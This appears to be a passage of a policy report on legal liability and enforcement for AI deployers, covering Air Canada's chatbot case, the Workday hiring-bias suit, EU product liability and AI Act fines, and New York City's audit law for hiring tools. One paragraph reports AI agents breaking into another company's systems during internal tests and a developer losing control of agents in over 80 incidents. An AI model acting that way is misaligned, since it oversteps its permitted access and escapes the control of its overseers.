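Penalties cannot deter software, which strengthens the case for holding deployers liable, because someone who can be deterred has to install the controls. This matters more the more a system can do by itself. A tool that only shows a recruiter a score leaves her own incentives in place, at least if she has time to think about the score, while a tool that sends rejections automatically bypasses them.

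### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. People are responsible for something only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition because it decides how the machine will behave. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

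His argument is about fair blame, and it is weaker as an argument against legal liability. Many legal rules make a party pay whether or not it could have predicted the exact harm. Employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they made them carefully.

A gap in liability is most plausible where a claimant has to prove negligence, which usually requires that the harm was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on injuries caused by autonomous agents in the United States, argues that developers should not escape liability merely because the particular chain of events was new or obscure. A bank that uses a model to judge thousands of people can foresee that the model will misjudge some of them, even if the bank cannot say whom or why.

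Deployers may also remain morally responsible for what an AI agent does. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that whoever puts an agent to work must answer for its actions regardless of fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. On this view, a bank cannot refuse to discuss a bad decision on the ground that nobody there expected it, though this does not prove that the bank deserves punishment.

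In practice, Bovens's problem of many hands is often a bigger obstacle, because AI spreads the work across several organisations. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the finished system and the deployer. This assumes that each party knows enough to do its part, and the paper argues that AI agents widen the existing differences in what the parties know. A bank sees which customers it refuses but not how the model was trained, while the model's provider is in the opposite position, so each can honestly say that someone else has the knowledge it lacks.

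### The reviewer who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019), the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

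The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 partly fits this description. The car's software failed to identify a pedestrian correctly, and Uber had switched off the vehicle's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had designed a job that required her to pay attention for long periods to a car that mostly drove itself.

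A loan reviewer can end up in the same position without anyone being careless. Suppose she has two minutes for each file and sees a score but not the reasons for it, and her managers expect her to approve most of the software's recommendations. She formally makes the decision but has neither the time nor the information to make a different one. Agents that act continuously are even harder to oversee. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for its user, who would lose the benefit of delegating the work if they checked every action.

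A deployer keeps its legal duty when it adds a human reviewer. The law on lending, hiring or personal data binds the organisation, which acts through its employees. In a 2024 case against the German company juris, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company cannot escape liability under the GDPR simply by showing that someone under its authority failed to follow instructions. The AI Act's rules on human oversight will reinforce this once they apply, because they also bind the deployer.

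Review can still reduce the deployer's liability. A careful reviewer may correct a mistake before it does harm, and good records of her work help show that the bank took reasonable care. She can also be personally liable for deliberate wrongdoing, for example if she refuses applicants because of their religion.

### Three court cases

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) tested whether a company could deny responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a web page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

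Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" because the airline seemed to be treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, but the reasoning in this one relies on ordinary negligence law, and other courts could easily follow it.

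*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the liability of the provider. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software had screened him out of jobs at many companies because of his race, age and disability. US discrimination law covers employers and their agents, in the legal sense of those who act on their behalf. According to Akin Gump's *Court allows discrimination claims against AI hiring tool to proceed*, the court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates. The degree of automation mattered a great deal, because a firm that sells spreadsheets does not become an employer's agent when a recruiter uses one to list candidates.

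In May 2025, the court let Mobley notify other applicants who might join the age claim against Workday, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over neutral-looking criteria, according to HR Dive, but age discrimination was still among the allegations in June. That month, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the newest claims. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday's conduct at its headquarters there even when the applicants and jobs are elsewhere. Lin also refused to dismiss a claim that the software penalises signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, but she dismissed one about Asian American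 applicants because the plaintiffs had added it improperly.

Workday says the allegations are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. If the agent theory succeeds, applicants will be able to sue one provider over the practices of many employers, without releasing those employers from their own liability.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after the company's own AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI was both provider and deployer of the agents, and the state is suing over the company's own conduct. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face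 hack*). He also calls its practices a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. On this theory, the state does not have to prove that an AI agent intended anything, because the agents' acts are evidence of what the company did or failed to do.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count differently. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits and change its practices, which may matter far more to a company of that size. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory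 has identified. The court has not yet ruled on the state's theory.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, starts to apply on 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component is also liable, which can include the provider of an AI model inside another company's product. A deployer is not normally liable unless it substantially modifies the product or sells it under its own name.

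The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must also consider its ability to keep learning after its sale. This narrows the responsibility gap, since a manufacturer cannot escape liability just by saying that the system learned the dangerous behaviour later.

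The directive helps people injured by a surgical robot, for example, but is of almost no use to a rejected loan applicant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Under its recitals, discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not create liability on their own. The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims against deployers as well as providers. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

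### One wrongful loan refusal

Suppose a woman in Berlin asks her bank for a €15,000 loan in January 2027. The bank uses software to read applicants' bank statements, which a vendor built on another company's language model. The software mistakes her monthly payments to her parents in Turkey for repayments on a hidden loan and recommends refusal. A reviewer with two minutes for the file agrees. She borrows elsewhere at 12% interest instead of 7%, which costs her about €2,200 more over five years.

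| Party | Who can act against it | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The applicant, under data protection law | The bank broke the GDPR, for instance by using inaccurate data, and this caused her loss |
| Bank | The applicant, under equality law | Facts suggesting that the software disadvantages her ethnic group; the bank must then rebut or justify this |
| Bank | The data protection authority, which can fine it | A breach of the GDPR, even if the applicant lost no money |
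| Software vendor | The bank, under their contract | The software did not perform as the contract promised |
| Software vendor | The applicant, in limited cases | The vendor broke its own GDPR duties or in effect made the decision |
| Model provider | The vendor, under their contract | The model did not perform as promised, subject to any limit on liability |
| Model provider | The European Commission, which can fine it | A breach of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
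| Reviewer | The bank, as her employer | Fault on her part; German courts usually excuse slight negligence |

The applicant's best claim is against the bank under data protection law. The record of a loan that does not exist is inaccurate personal data, and the extra interest is a measurable loss. She has to show that the bank would have lent to her if the record had been correct. If she proves the breach and the loss it caused, the bank has to show that it was not responsible in any way, and blaming the reviewer or the vendor will probably not be enough.

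The discrimination claim would help other customers more, because it challenges how the software treats everyone in her position, but it is much harder to prove. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a case about a car loan, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. She would need evidence that the software makes this mistake more often for a particular ethnic group, such as people of Turkish descent, and one refusal is not enough to show that.

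The vendor made the mistake, but she has no contract with it. If it only processed data on the bank's instructions, it is liable to her under the GDPR only for breaching a processor's duties. The SCHUFA judgment offers another route to a claim against it if the bank relied so heavily on the vendor's recommendation that the vendor in effect made the decision. The model provider's connection to her is even less direct. Neither company faces the AI Act's duties for high-risk credit scoring until December 2027 at the earliest.

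She can't start any of these claims until she learns what the software recorded about her. Under EU consumer credit rules, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, the bank must tell her if it assesses her creditworthiness automatically, and she can then ask for an explanation and a human review. She would find out about the hidden loan only if the bank's explanation were detailed enough to mention it.

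## How breaches by deployers come to light

The Berlin loan applicant at least knows that her bank refused her, and the law lets her ask why. A job applicant whom software ranks 400th out of 500 usually isn't told about the ranking, so evidence of a breach has to come from someone who can compare many cases or require the deployer to open its records.

### Where evidence can come from

| Channel | Who holds the information | Who can demand it | Where it fails |
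|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and documentation | The deployer, or the provider if the tool runs on its servers | Regulators with investigative powers | Regulators seldom ask without a prior suspicion |
| Mandatory audits | The auditor and the deployer | Depends on the law; sometimes anyone can read a summary | The deployer may decide that it does not need an audit |
| Public registers | A government body | Anyone | They contain only what organisations report |
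| Incident reports | The deployer or provider | The regulator that receives them | Biased scores rarely look like an incident |
| Complaints | The subject | Nobody; the subject has to come forward | The subject may not know that the system exists |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Nobody | They risk their jobs, and few of them see the whole system |
| Journalists | Their sources, and public bodies | Reporters can demand records only from public bodies | Private deployers can refuse |
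| Court disclosure | The parties to a lawsuit | A claimant whose case a judge allows to proceed | The claimant needs a plausible case before seeing the evidence |

Incident reports work best for events that people notice, such as a crash or a data leak. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can count. But an employer can report only what it has noticed, and when a tool gives older applicants slightly lower scores, there is no single event to notice.

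Employees sometimes notice problems with an AI system. In 2018 Reuters, citing people familiar with the project, revealed that Amazon had built and then abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

Journalists can also test a system themselves if they get hold of it. After a long series of freedom of information requests, the city of Rotterdam gave the newsroom Lighthouse Reports a model that it had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The reporters found that being a woman or a parent, among other characteristics, raised a person's risk score. A private company, such as a bank, could have refused these requests.

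Courts can compel private companies to hand over documents, but usually only after a claimant has described the wrong in some detail. Kistler and Bhaumik therefore had to explain how Eightfold's scoring works before they could demand any of its records.

### What an auditor can see

How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. If she sees only published documents, she can check that they exist and agree with each other. If she has results for each group, such as how many men and women applied and how many advanced, she can measure a disparity but not explain it.

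She learns more if she can submit test applications and change one detail at a time, such as a name or a graduation year, to see whether the score changes. With access to the model, its code and its training data, she can look for why the score changed and for problems that ordinary test cases would miss.

An auditor with full access to the software still can't see how recruiters use it. She also has to interview them, watch them work, and find out what score an applicant needs before anybody reads the application. An audit of the software alone could miss a breach that results from the cut-off the employer chose.

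### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023 after two delays. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

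The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. A candidate can ask in writing what data the tool collects and where it comes from, and the law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the employer has 30 days to answer unless the information is already on its website. The notice must also explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

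The law sets no limit on the disparity an audit may show, so an employer can publish an audit that shows a large one and keep using the tool, although discrimination law still applies. The audit also does not cover age or disability, so it would not have tested Derek Mobley's claim that Workday's software screened him out because he was over 40.

Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so nobody can say in advance how much a breach will cost.

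The definition of a covered tool has mattered more than any of these duties. A tool counts only if it "substantially assists or replaces" a person's discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that DCWP's rules recognise only three ways of doing so: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors.

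Suppose two companies buy the same software, which scores applicants from 0 to 5. The first rejects everyone who scores below 3 without reading their applications, so the law applies to it. The law does not apply to the second, which gives equal weight to the score, the résumé and a work sample. Someone who applies to both companies sees the same web form and cannot tell which company is required to have an audit.

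Each employer decides for itself whether Local Law 144 covers it, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge its decision. Regulators often let companies judge whether a rule applies to them. But an employer that considers itself exempt from this law files nothing, unlike taxpayers, who work out what they owe but file a return that the tax authority can check.

### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

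Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law from a job applicant's position. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

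They found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. Eleven employers had posted both.

The students in the study did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers send to applicants later. But the researchers had deliberately added employers already known to have published audits to the list they sampled from, which would tend to raise the rate. Most of the other employers had hired Cornell graduates, and employers that hire warehouse staff or cashiers may behave differently.

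It is tempting to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, but the study does not support this. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a state in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing disclosure is a breach, because they cannot tell whether the law applies. They give seven possible explanations for a missing report or notice. The employer may:

- use no such tool
- use one without having heard of the law
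- have decided that its tool falls outside the definition
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit that it has chosen not to publish
- send its notices by email or post
- have posted the documents where hardly anyone would find them

Some of these are breaches and others are legal. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. That may be an intended effect of the law, although the company's applicants there could equally face human reviewers who are more biased.

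Null compliance makes every published compliance rate hard to interpret. Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not those the law covers, so nobody knows whether 18 reports from 391 employers is poor compliance or nearly complete compliance with a very narrow law. The same problem could arise in Colorado, where deployers will decide whether a tool "materially influences" a decision.

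### The four-fifths ratio

Local Law 144 audits report an "impact ratio", which compares how often a tool selects different groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Auditing the Audits*. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.8.

That figure is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. If 39 women had advanced instead of 40, the ratio would have been 0.78. A ratio below 0.8 does not prove unlawful discrimination, which can also occur when the ratio is higher.

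For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 1, meaning parity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the selection rates are 0.14 for men and 0.06 for women, a ratio of 0.43.

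### Why published audits may flatter the tools

Wright and colleagues found 13 audit reports after removing duplicates. Of the 386 impact ratios in these reports, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors of hiring tools said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then refused to publish it.

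Employers have a reason to hold back a bad result. Publishing it could help a rejected applicant sue, while the maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500), and an employer that expects no inspection may not expect to pay it. State law adds to the legal risk of publishing. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that an employer in New York State can be liable for a tool's discriminatory effect even if it adopted the tool to make hiring more consistent. The federal risk may be shrinking. A former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission writes in Tech Policy Press' *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking this part of civil rights law.

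Selective publishing can badly mislead readers. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 60 get at least one ratio below 0.8. If all 40 employers with good results publish but only 10 of the others do, 80% of the 50 published reports will look fine, compared with 40% of all the audits.

Wright and colleagues cannot show that this happened in New York. They know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, but the employer did not answer their questions and may have stopped using the tool.

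### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found more audit reports. They collected 44, which covered 116 audits because one report often covers several tools or types of job. The work took hundreds of hours. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

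In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the nine out of 386 in the earlier study, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one places it among the 53%. The finding weakens the suspicion that employers publish only good news, since more than half of these audits contained a result that could raise legal concerns. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, or by race and sex combined.

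The reported ratios may also be wrong because applicants often decline to state their sex or race. 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. If 20 more women had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and none had advanced, the women's true selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. If all 20 had advanced, the rate would be 60 out of 120 and the ratio would be 1.

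Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resemble the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot for documents that some vendors presented as proof of fairness.

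The law also lets an employer use an audit based on other employers' data. Several companies posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and many of the results were identical, apparently because the audits shared the same analysis. A reader of one company's audit often can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from that company.

About 16% of reports used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real applications. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit showed nothing about how the tool treats people.

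### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, reported on how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and conducted the ones with the identical HireVue results, so their firm has an interest in how strictly the city interprets the law.

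Their account also shows that DCWP took the 32 companies from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers that had already published audits. The agency therefore checked the employers that had complied most visibly and learned nothing about the far larger number that had posted none.

The agency received only two complaints about hiring tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by phoning 311, the city's general hotline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. An operator advised one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

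Better call handling would help only a little. DCWP invites complaints about missing audits, summaries and notices, but an applicant who gets no notice has no reason to think that software scored her. Applicants are therefore less likely to complain about an employer whose breach is more serious.

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but given null compliance, the lack of evidence means very little. The agency's lack of resources was a stronger defence. In her *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of DCWP at the time told the city council that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this. But the Comptroller found that DCWP had largely ignored the help it did have, including its own enforcement workbook and the city's technology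 office.

Sources disagree on whether DCWP had the legal power to do more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare, and the agency's commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). DCWP could at least have asked some of the silent employers whether they used a scoring tool.

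The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding breaches without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. These refusals matter more than the promises because they leave enforcement dependent on complaints.

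### What the city changed in 2026

DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the agency's budget and staff, and that a new research and analytics division lets it conduct more data-driven investigations. The agency's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions. Levine spoke at the city council's first citywide hearing on AI in October, shortly after a speech stressing enforcement of existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

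The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A separate bill would create an AI office with an online complaint portal. More staff and a better portal should help with the failures the Comptroller found, but they do not change who decides whether Local Law 144 applies.

In February 2026, in an unrelated campaign, DCWP (2026) announced that it was sending compliance notices to more than 270 registered employment agencies across the city. It knew whom to write to because employment agencies have to register. The city has no such list of employers that score applicants with software.

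### Government agencies as deployers

Government agencies also use AI to make decisions about people, and New York City does have a register of its agencies' tools. Local Law 35 requires each city agency to report every year on the algorithmic tools it has used. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, these reports include each tool's purpose, data, vendor and start date. Agencies can leave out information if disclosing it would break a law or endanger public safety. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (2026) published the latest report in March, and it covers more tools and more agencies than any earlier report.

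New York City's AI governance is still incomplete. In 2023 the State Comptroller examined a sample of city agencies, including the police and the child welfare service, and criticised "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI across city government. A 2026 follow-up found that the city had only partly carried out his recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city had defined AI and begun to assess risks, but some assessments were voluntary, and it relied on agencies to report their own tools. It also had no formal process for public concerns. In 2025 the Comptroller also found that the state government lacked an effective framework for its own agencies' AI.

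A missing entry in the city's register could therefore mean that the agency has no such tool or that it has not reported one. A missing audit on an employer's website is ambiguous in the same way. But the Comptroller can go into an agency, ask for its records, publish what he finds, and return three years later to see what has changed. No one routinely does this to private employers, so outsiders know more about the weaknesses in the city's own AI oversight than about those at almost any company there.

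The city council passed another set of laws, the GUARD Act, in November 2025. Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) counted it as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's own algorithms. The laws create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to examine agencies' tools and, according to the New York City Council (2025), investigate complaints from the public. The office must also publish a list of the AI systems that it has assessed before agencies start using them. It was due to exist by June 2026. In August, City Hall said that the budget had six positions for the office. It had announced nothing else about the office's work.

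### A register, a scope test and the power to investigate

Wright and colleagues would start by changing the scope test to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, regardless of how the employer claims to use it. Both companies in the earlier example would then need an audit, and an applicant who knew that a company used the tool would also know that the law applied. But an employer that barely looks at the scores would have to pay for an audit too.

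Connecticut's law has a broader test and lighter duties. It covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, and it requires employers to give notice but not to commission audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The rules take effect in October 2027. A missing notice would be less ambiguous there, but it could still mean that the employer had judged its tool not to be a substantial factor.

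A well-designed register would bring more breaches to light. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place, in a standard format, and keep the old versions. That would have saved researchers hundreds of hours and stopped employers from silently replacing their results. But an employer that thinks the law does not apply to it would still send nothing. Closing that gap would require all employers above a certain size to file a short statement every year, even if only to declare that they use no scoring tool or to explain why theirs is exempt. Failing to file would then be a breach, and inspectors could check whether the statements were true.

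The EU's database for high-risk systems will cover only some deployers. Providers will have to register their hiring tools, and public authorities will have to register their use of them, but private employers will not have to register theirs. An applicant will be able to look up whether a tool exists, but not whether the company that rejected her uses it.

Filing audits would not by itself make employers reveal bad results. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, so that an employer with a poor result would have to change its tool and not merely publish evidence against itself. They also note that employers that audit and publish honestly have no safe harbour, or legal protection. Such protection would probably lead more employers to publish their audits, but it could also deprive applicants harmed by the tool of a good legal claim.

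The power to investigate matters most for employers that have published nothing. DCWP's experience suggests that a regulator also needs technical staff and a duty to inspect some employers without waiting for a complaint. Inspecting even a small random sample of employers that have published nothing would give the first real estimate of how many of them use a covered tool.

None of these changes would supply the missing data on applicants' race and sex. Employers cannot force applicants to state either, so even an inspector with access to every record may have to estimate whether a tool treats them fairly.

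## What oversight bodies can do, and what they have done

New York City's consumer agency could fine employers that broke Local Law 144, but it had little expertise in AI and received only two complaints in two years. Besides the power to punish, an oversight body needs a mandate that covers the deployer, the authority to demand information, staff who can understand the answers, and money to pay them. It also needs enough independence to act against a large company or the government that funds it. If it must publish its decisions, other deployers can see what happens to those caught breaking the law.

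| Body | What it can demand | What it can impose | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU national authority | Documents, inspections and, in some cases, source code | Fines and withdrawal of a system | Depends largely on national law |
| EU AI Office | Documents, access to systems, inspections | Fines, daily penalties, orders | Its decisions, with the company's name |
| Colorado attorney general | Documents and testimony | Penalties and orders, through a court | Court filings |
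| Court | Evidence from the parties to a case | Damages, orders, annulment | Judgments, but rarely the terms of a settlement |
| Legislative inquiry | Usually witnesses and papers | Nothing directly | Usually a full report |
| Private assessor | Whatever the company agrees to | Nothing | Whatever the agreement allows |

### Which EU states have an authority

Most deployers in the EU answer to a national market surveillance authority. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the general-purpose models that underlie many AI products. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus also gave the Office sole charge of most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office supervises a deployer only if it belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. For example, Google would answer to the Office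 if it screened its own applicants with a tool built on its own model, but a retailer that bought the same tool would answer to its national authority.

That authority may not exist yet. Member states had to appoint theirs by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, tracks each country's progress. As of 17 June, it counted nine states that had appointed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify AI products. They were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve others had draft laws, announcements or one of the two authorities, and six had appointed neither.

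In July, Germany joined the nine states with appointed authorities. The Bundestag made the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates electricity and telecommunications, the central supervisor, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*. The official gazette published the law on 28 July (Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026)). At least ten of the 27 member states had appointed authorities by August. The figure for December is probably higher, since Poland's bill had passed its lower house in June. But in September, ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, which introduces a database of these authorities, still described member states as setting up their arrangements.

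A state's formal appointments do not show whether its authorities can do the work. Spain has had an AI supervisory agency since 2023 but is among the twelve incomplete states because its notifying authority was still only a proposal. Elsewhere, a ministry or telecoms regulator may have been appointed without having hired anyone to examine a hiring tool. The German states said through the Bundesrat (2026), their chamber in the federal parliament, that they lacked the expertise to enforce the AI Act's bans. They asked the government to consider giving the whole task to one federal body.

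*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, counts more than 2,200 authorities with power to enforce the Act. Most are existing regulators of products such as toys and lifts, and 208 are bodies that protect fundamental rights. The total seems to contradict all this, but a lift regulator would be little help to an applicant rejected by a hiring tool.

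### Fines under the AI Act

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three ceilings for fines. A company that uses a banned system can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including a deployer's duties under Article 26, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority false information.

For small companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps" for all violations except breaches of the bans. Orrick defines these as companies that have outgrown the small-business category but employ fewer than 750 people and stay below certain financial limits. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €3 million for breaching Article 26, down from €15 million.

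The list of duties that carry the €15 million fine leaves out Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. The AI Office can still fine the companies it supervises for breaking any provision of the Act. For every other deployer, the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law. Each member state also decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies.

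Article 26 does not apply until December 2027, so for now deployers can be fined mainly for breaking the bans and the transparency rules. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, gives the example of a shop whose cameras read customers' emotions to choose which advertisements to show them. Since 2 August, the shop has had to put up a clear notice. Providers of existing systems got four extra months to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but deployers got no extra time.

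### The AI Office since August 2026

One of the AI Office's two sets of powers covers general-purpose models. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. Stan (2026) reported on these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when they took effect on 2 August.

The Office's powers over AI systems come from the Omnibus. The Office can begin with a "simple request" for information. The company may decline to answer, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. The Office can then issue a formal decision requiring an answer. Officials can then enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. They can also order a company to give them access to an AI system and explain how it works.

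The company can end an investigation by offering commitments, which the Office can make binding. If the company stalls, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, that is €500,000 a day. The Office must publish its decisions, including the names of the parties and any penalties. Companies can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

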